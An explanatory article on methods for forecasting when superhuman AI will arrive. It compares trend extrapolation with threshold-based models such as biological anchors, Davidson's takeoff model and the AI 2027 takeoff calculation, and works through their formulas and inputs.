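# Top-down and bottom-up forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive

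## Two ways to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive

Superhuman AI means artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people, either at one kind of work, such as programming, or at virtually every cognitive task. Anyone who wants to prepare for it needs some idea of when it will arrive, and researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish estimates. These differ by decades, and a single forecaster's estimate can move by years within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They work at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027.

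A top-down forecaster assumes an end state or threshold for superhuman AI and derives dates, earlier steps or consequences from it. For example, they might suppose that an AI outperforms the best programmers by March 2027 and work out what would follow, or describe such an AI and list what it could do that current systems can't. A bottom-up forecaster measures what current AI can do and how fast it is improving, then extrapolates.

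The two methods rest on different assumptions. A top-down forecast assumes a starting condition, such as a certain capability or amount of computing power by a stated date. If that condition is never met, the forecast won't describe what happens, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. A bottom-up forecast assumes that a trend will continue and, less obviously, that the measured quantity tracks the ability that matters.

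"Top-down" and "bottom-up" describe a difference in reasoning and aren't a standard classification. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses five other headings in its review of methods: trusting experts, intuition informed by arguments, extending trends in AI companies' revenue, estimating the computing power that would match a human brain, and extending trends in benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI ability). The brain estimates lean top-down because they begin with a requirement, while revenue and benchmark trends lean bottom-up. Expert judgement could be either, and is usually an unrecorded mixture of both.

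### Assumed futures outside AI

Planners in other fields have long reasoned from assumed futures, mostly for purposes other than prediction. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI strategy, describes scenario planning as a set of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, and recommends using it alongside forecasting. The oil company Shell writes energy scenarios in which geopolitics and supply bottlenecks speed up or slow the spread of a technology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pairs stories about how societies develop with modelled economic baselines.

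The European think tank CFG drew on both methods when it built a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into roughly ten types. They said they left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the combination is unlikely. The number of remaining scenarios therefore can't be used to calculate a probability, and CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive".

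Backcasting is even closer to top-down forecasting. The planner chooses a future, usually a desirable one such as a low-emission energy system, and works back to the present, asking at each step what would have to be in place just before. The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982. He meant it for planning routes to a goal and finding out what they would require, not for estimating the goal's probability. Similarly, working back from superhuman AI along a coherent path shows which developments to watch for, but it doesn't give a probability unless someone assigns probabilities to the steps.

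### The milestones

"Superhuman AI" and "artificial general intelligence" are both too vague for anyone to forecast when they will arrive. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the second term with narrower ones, and four of its milestones recur in the current debate.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does | With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer |
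| Automated Coder (AC) | All of a leading AI company's coding | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of AI research, including the choice of experiments | Roughly, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

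Going from AC to SAR mostly requires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. An AC writes and runs whatever experiment a person asks for, while a SAR also decides which experiments are worth the computing time.

The definitions have changed, which makes old and new dates hard to compare. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) introduced the SAR as an AI that matches the best human researcher while working 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. The group's later definition drops both multiples. Similarly, AC requires less efficiency than SC. A SAR date from November 2026 therefore refers to an easier milestone than one from April 2025, and some of the apparent movement in forecasts over that period comes from the changed definitions.

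All four milestones are defined by what an AI could do, and employers might take years to put those abilities to use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in November 2026, listed other end points people have in mind when they discuss timelines: an effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. Two people can agree on every technical question and still give dates years apart because they are forecasting different events.

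### What a stated date means

The timeline is the time until a milestone, and takeoff is the course of progress after it. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured takeoff from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forecasters can use years of test results to estimate timelines, but takeoff depends on how fast research goes once AI does most of it, and no company has yet reached that point. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust his group's model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff.

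Takeoff forecasts are usually conditional, meaning they give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date was July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval for superintelligence from June 2027 to beyond 2100. An unconditional forecast requires multiplying these conditional probabilities by the probability that the coder arrives in March 2027. If that probability is 10%, this scenario adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of a SAR by July 2027, and the rest has to come from other scenarios.

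Timeline forecasts have conditions too, though readers often miss them. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or companies. The forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone who expects governments to slow AI development should predict a later date, even if they accept every technical claim.

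A forecaster can report either the median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, or the mode, the most likely date. For AI the mode usually comes first, because a milestone can't arrive before today but could take many decades, which gives the distribution a long tail. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A distribution this skewed can peak well before its median, and even the peak year may hold only a modest share of the probability.

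The use of different statistics to summarize forecasts has caused confusion. AI 2027 depicts a superhuman coder in 2027, which was among the most likely years in its authors' models, but Lifland's own median at publication was 2030. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that on the main points the scenario depicts what its authors thought most likely, though one could argue over whether that meant the median or the mode. When the AI Futures Project published a new model, several newspapers reported that the group's forecast had moved much later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the reporters had compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The group's forecast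 had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied, and the group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

### A worked example

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the horizon is H0 today and doubles every d months. After t months it is H0 × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to a threshold H*, at which the AI would count as superhuman, and solving for t gives

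t = d × log2(H*/H0)

If the horizon is 4 hours at 80% success and doubles every 4 months, it will reach a threshold of 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work, in about 36 months. That is 500-fold growth, or just under nine doublings. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

Tripling the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 hours adds about 1.6 doublings and moves the forecast out by half a year, to about 42 months. Keeping the threshold at 2,000 hours but raising the doubling time by half, to 6 months, moves the forecast out by a year and a half, to about 54 months. The doubling time has a larger effect because the formula multiplies by it but takes the logarithm of the threshold.

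Forecasters make changes of this size in practice. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, the same factor of three as above. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. New test results justified the shorter doubling time, but he lowered the required horizon because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His impression is some evidence, but it doesn't measure how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. These changes and some smaller revisions moved his median for the arrival of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

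Disagreement about the threshold can be much wider than a factor of three. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the same measured horizon, 15 minutes at 80% success, and the same central doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. In the bare formula, with 2,000 hours to a work-year, Jurkovic's threshold is about 45 months away and Lifland's about 73, a gap of more than two years between people who agree on all the data. (Their actual model has further adjustments, including doublings that may get shorter, and gives earlier dates.)

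One difficulty is that the threshold depends on the test. They suggested that a threshold of six months might be enough for real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives. The ten-year threshold applies to an extension of the existing test suite, with human times collected by its makers' method.

The doubling time is a serious source of uncertainty, as is the threshold. Lifland's interval for the threshold gives arrival times from about 42 to 104 months. With the threshold fixed at ten years, the pair's interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, gives arrival times from about 41 to 147 months. The trend has been measured over only a few years, so estimates of its speed over the next ten could be far off.

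The threshold H* is a top-down assumption about what superhuman AI requires, while H0 and d are bottom-up measurements. Nearly every dated forecast uses both kinds of input. A trend alone can predict the horizon in a given year but not whether an AI with that horizon is superhuman, and a threshold alone gives no date.

Revenue forecasts have the same structure. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The growth rate comes from data, but the forecast also assumes that revenue of $100 trillion would mark the arrival of general AI, and the group says it's unclear what the right threshold is.

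Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never reaches the threshold, so the formula gives no date. Partly for that reason, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which is more closely related to the milestone. They still have to decide how large a speedup counts as an Automated Coder, and they can't determine that by measuring today's engineers.

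## Theoretical models of what superhuman AI would require

Forecasters who can't derive a threshold from current AI can look to biology for one. The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, so the computation that produced it might indicate how much an AI would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this idea. Her draft report, known as "biological anchors", was more than 200 pages long and shaped the debate about timelines for years. Its predicted dates are now outdated, but researchers can check each of its inputs against later data.

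Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her milestone concerns AI's effects, whereas SC, AC, SAR and TED-AI concern its abilities.

### The biological anchors

Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. She measured computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

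For the first question she weighted several hypotheses, which the research institute Epoch AI sets out in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
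| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

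For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra counted operations directly. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. She raised her lifetime figure from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones, and partly because the lower figure implied that some existing AI systems should already have been transformative.

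The neural network and genome anchors require a longer calculation. Cotra started from the brain's operations per second and estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a comparable network would have. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its data and its performance, then gave the number of data points needed to train it. The total is

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

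The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Nobody knew the right value for a transformative model. Cotra let it range over nine orders of magnitude and called it her largest source of uncertainty.

She answered the second question by extending three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

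Together these trends determine the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms need only a ninth as much computation as in 2022 to reach the same performance, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 9 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better training data can also reduce the computation needed. Multiplying Cotra's three trends for the years after 2025 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year.

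Cotra estimated the probability of transformative AI by a given year as roughly the share of the weighted requirements that a developer could afford by then. She calculated 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What went wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon deliver the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from an easier milestone, as with the later SAR dates. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still thought that algorithmic efficiency doubled every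 two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year.

That input turned out to be the worst error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%, or threefold. By his figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected 3.6-fold, or only 2.5-fold if her later trends are the right comparison. Alexander estimated that effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

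Cotra had very little evidence about how fast algorithms improve, and wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her model. Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model nobody has trained. Even without that adjustment, the halving time implies that algorithms become only about 1.7 times more efficient each year. Alexander attributes this low figure to the choice of task, arguing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones and that matching an old image classifier was easy.

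The corrected rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a threefold to fourfold improvement a year, though one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That analysis includes improvements made after a model's initial training, and it measures how much less compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached.

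In a reply to the review, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned Cotra's estimate that machine learning was some 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had drawn on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have no bearing on the algorithms of 2020, and Schneider-Joseph pointed out that they would have produced much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. If so, the starting point was arbitrary, and measuring progress since 2020 more accurately wouldn't fix it.

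Alexander judged the headline date to be about twenty years too late, but he could only compare it with other people's current forecasts because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The errors in the inputs are better established, because measurements have since replaced those estimates.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Cotra's trends don't depend on what AI can do, but AI that does part of the research should speed up the rest. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in 2023. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he credits Cotra's report as the inspiration for his framework, in which capabilities rise continuously with training compute.

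Davidson's model ties effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Its two main assumptions are the effective compute required to train an AI that can do every task, originally set at 10^36 FLOP, and how much less is required for partial automation. Davidson's central estimate was that effective compute must grow by two orders of magnitude to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and by another four to reach 100%. He drew on evidence such as how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

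The simulation then runs year by year. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the effective compute of the largest training run. The resulting AI automates more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, so the next increase comes sooner. Investment also rises once AI's economic potential is obvious. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports that running the model many times with varied inputs gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could automate 20% of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson also expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation.

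In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox (2025) re-ran the model with newer data and made two changes. Faster growth in effective compute by itself moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement 5,000-fold, to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, by itself moved it to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's average across scenarios, some of which have growth slowing down, was about 2030. Alexander took his figures from this work, but his summary, that the model gives 2030 once the growth rates are right, leaves out the lower compute requirement.

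Crox derived the lower requirement by estimating that the best models of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using Davidson's distances to find how much more compute full automation would take. This replaces a requirement derived from brains with one inferred from existing AI, which seems to me an improvement in principle.

 But the 2.5% is a judgement that he says is hard to ground in data, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

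### The feedback law

Several papers from 2026 reduce the feedback to a single equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a formula that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how progress responds to extra researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles progress, because people duplicate each other's work. β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E = kA. Substituting this gives

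dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

If ε is zero, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If ε is negative, growth slows down, and if it's positive, growth speeds up as A rises. In that last case A passes every finite level by a time T*. Adding up the time each small gain takes, from the starting value A0 to infinity, gives

T* = 1/(ε × c × A0^ε) = 1/(εg)

where g is the initial growth rate. With g = 1 per year, ε = 0.5 gives 2 years and ε = 0.2 gives 5. A growth rate of 1 means that software improves about 2.7-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress. Growth has doubled its pace halfway to T* and is ten times as fast after nine-tenths of the time.

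T* counts from the moment AI does all the research. The law therefore describes takeoff and gives no date for the start.

The infinity marks the point where the model fails. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation might still fit well over a large range of capabilities before some limit applies. One such limit is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI to the improved AI it helps build. Ord shows that A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are.

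Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, similarly prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity in their version of the model. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a delay doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. They also let improvements arrive at random, which turns T* from a single date into a probability distribution. Even for an observer who knows all the parameters, the uncertainty about T* doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining as the explosion approaches.

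### Evidence on returns to research effort

Researchers usually report the balance between λ and β as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. An r of 1.25 means that each doubling of research inputs yields 1.25 doublings of software performance. Since ε = β(r − 1), progress accelerates after full automation only if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + ε, so his values aren't directly comparable.)

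The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. If software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same ε and initial growth rate, Li and colleagues calculate a T* of 16.65 months as an illustration, not a forecast. T* is very sensitive to r. With β held at 1 and the initial growth rate unchanged, T* is about 32 months if r is 1.2 and about 7 months if r is 1.9, and there is no explosion if r is below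 1.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas the economic theory behind the equation normally has λ at or below 1. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β unchanged would put r just below 1, though a proper re-estimate would change both.

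Other problems could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers from the number of authors publishing in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after initial training, which would raise r if included. And they measure how efficiently developers train models, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run.

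Even a high r might not be enough if experiments need ever more chips. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances so far took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed.

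### From inputs to dates

Models like these are useful for finding out which inputs matter, provided that someone varies them. The blogger nostalgebraist argued early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He mainly questioned the assumed fall in the price of computation, which held up, but he also mentioned how little evidence there was on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered such rates as single values instead of distributions, which made the forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review.

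Forecasts that assume similar compute requirements can still give very different dates. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* put the requirement for transformative AI at about 10^32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude, based largely on intuition. A commenter compared this with an aggressive run of Davidson's model, which had a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP. That run gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, with a median date in late 2033, while the post gave transformative AI a 2% chance by 2030. At recent growth rates, a tenfold difference in the requirement shifts the date by only a year or two, so most of the gap must come from other differences, including the different milestones.

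In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended using the biological anchors to bound timelines rather than pinpoint them. He argued that if developers are likely to meet even some of the more extreme requirements this century, transformative AI this century is plausible whichever anchor is right. Faster growth in effective compute strengthens that argument because it shortens the time between reaching the low anchors and the high ones. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take about 33 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth and 13 years at 10.7-fold, if the faster rate could last that long.

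## Scenarios that start from an assumed milestone and date

Cotra and Davidson tried to work out what superhuman AI would require. Scenario writers can leave that question open and assume a milestone arrives on a certain date, then ask what would follow or what would have to come first. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, through a few years of rapid progress. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and, in one of the two endings, artificial superintelligence by December.

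AI 2027 says its team wrote the scenario forwards in time, without trying to reach any particular ending. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote the next one, and continued until the story ended. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They did choose the outcome of the second ending, in which humans stay in control, to show how things might go well from roughly the same premises.

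Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly works bottom-up, by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI research done by AI starts to change those trends, and the authors considered this part much less grounded. In the story, AI takes at most a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

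The top-down parts are the choice of date, which draws on a separate timelines model, and the takeoff supplement. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and calculate how long superintelligence would take from there.

### The takeoff calculation

They divided the route into three gaps: from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from the SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). On a logarithmic scale, a SIAR's lead over the best human researcher is twice the difference between the best and median researchers at a leading company. An ASI has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

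For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help or more computing power. They also estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster AI software improves with the AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Median date | Date in the story |
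|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The median human-only times add up to 118 years, which the multipliers compress into about one.

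The multiplier rises exponentially as researchers cross a gap. If it starts at a and ends at b, it equals a × (b/a)^x when they have covered a share x of the distance. Adding up the time each small step takes gives

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the human-only time and T is the calendar time. From SC to SAR, a is 5 and b is 25, so T is almost exactly a tenth of H. Four human-only years become 0.4 years, or about five months. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the median calendar time to about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave 0.3 years.

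The formula also reproduces their medians for the later gaps, 0.3 years from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 years from SIAR to ASI. These three medians add up to less than ten months, but the median for the whole route is about 13 months. Each distribution has a long upper tail, because a gap could last decades but can't be negative, and these tails raise the median of the sum.

### Where the inputs come from

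The four-year estimate for the gap between SC and SAR summarizes several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that researchers would need only new training environments, which would take them about two years. They gave a 30% chance that researchers would need new environments that also use much more compute, and another 30% that they would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. They guessed that either would take about five years.

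For the superhuman coder's multiplier, they estimated that coding would become about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments take time to run and people still have to choose and interpret them. They listed ways in which cheap coding could make better use of scarce chips:

- giving the most urgent project all the chips for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster)
- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2)
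- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2)
- testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5)

After a small deduction because copies of one AI share blind spots, the product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

When they extended this list to a SAR, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this also casts some doubt on the 5. They relied on two other methods for the SAR. The first starts with researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips. They estimated, from informal polls about working with less compute, that the chip shortage would reduce the gain to 7-fold. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and subtracted an amount for lost diversity, which gave 26. The second method uses interviews in which five current or former employees of leading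 AI companies estimated how much a huge, fast AI workforce would speed up progress. After adjustments, including the same factor of 2.5, it gave 24.

That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The shared factor doesn't explain why the two methods agree, but an error in it would shift both results. The later multipliers are also based on the survey, in which respondents attributed a 3.25-fold difference to research taste alone. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. The final multiplier of 2,000 is a further extrapolation, with a discount for diminishing returns.

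The one-year estimate depends heavily on these later multipliers. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the median human-only times would shrink to about nine months from SAR to SIAR and nearly four years from SIAR to ASI. Superintelligence would then take about five years instead of one.

The human-only times depend on similarly rough judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI that can replace a company's median researcher would arrive after about 10 years' worth of research effort, and that humans would need 5 more years to reach a SAR, which would increase total effort by half. The step from SAR to SIAR takes twice as many doublings, so effort must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the human-only time for the second would be 60 years instead of 19, and the calendar time from SAR to SIAR would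 rise from under four months to about eleven.

The assumption of 5 years implies returns to research effort, r, of about 4, well above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher value by arguing that most estimates measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result, and so miss abilities an old algorithm could hardly reach with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where no amount of study would make the former world champion Magnus Carlsen as good as the top programs. This is a reasonable argument that the usual estimates may be too low, but it doesn't establish a value of 4.

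Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, whom the authors consulted, expected a slower takeoff. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, and three gave one year from SAR to SIAR, compared with the supplement's 0.3 years for each step.

The published range for superintelligence is very wide, even though it leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as fixed. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The calculation is most useful for identifying which judgements a one-year takeoff depends on.

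### The other starting conditions

The date of the superhuman coder is only one of the things the scenario and its supplement take as given. Others include:

- **Computing power.** OpenBrain has the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, in 2027. The takeoff calculation assumes no increase in training compute after the superhuman coder.
- **Copies and speed.** About 5% of that compute runs 200,000 copies of the AI. Together they do the work of 50,000 top human experts, each sped up 30 times.
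- **Experiments.** By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain spends 25% of its compute on experiments and 6% on running 250,000 AI workers.
- **Competition.** Rival companies are three to nine months behind, and China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027.

Some of these conditions affect the speed of takeoff directly. With fewer chips, OpenBrain could run fewer AI workers and fewer experiments for them to learn from. The theft and the race with China mainly affect what people decide to do, such as whether OpenBrain slows down when its safety team raises the alarm.

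The assumed date also affects the takeoff estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles big enough to prevent a SAR in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder by then. If the coder arrives that early, the remaining obstacles are probably small. A coder that arrived in 2032 would be weaker evidence of this, although companies would probably have more chips by then. The supplement's estimate of a one-year takeoff therefore doesn't automatically apply to a later date.

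The group uses almost the same starting point in a tabletop exercise where participants act out the development of general AI. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI 2027 reports more than 30 versions of the exercise, whose participants have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. The exercise can show how people might respond to a superhuman coder, but it is not evidence of when one will arrive.

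### Writing forward without a fixed milestone

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), had no assumed milestone. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on to 2026. He intended to continue until the story reached an end such as a technological singularity, extinction or utopia. He worked in this order because he thought most authors know their ending and arrange the plot to reach it, whereas real events are not arranged to make a point.

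Some of his inputs were measured trends. He took Cotra's projections for the falling cost of training, sped them up by about 50% for the near term, and assumed somewhat less willingness to spend. By 2025 in his story, a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 costs ten million. Much of the rest came from asking what would really happen next. He admitted making things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, sometimes keeping an implausible development because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

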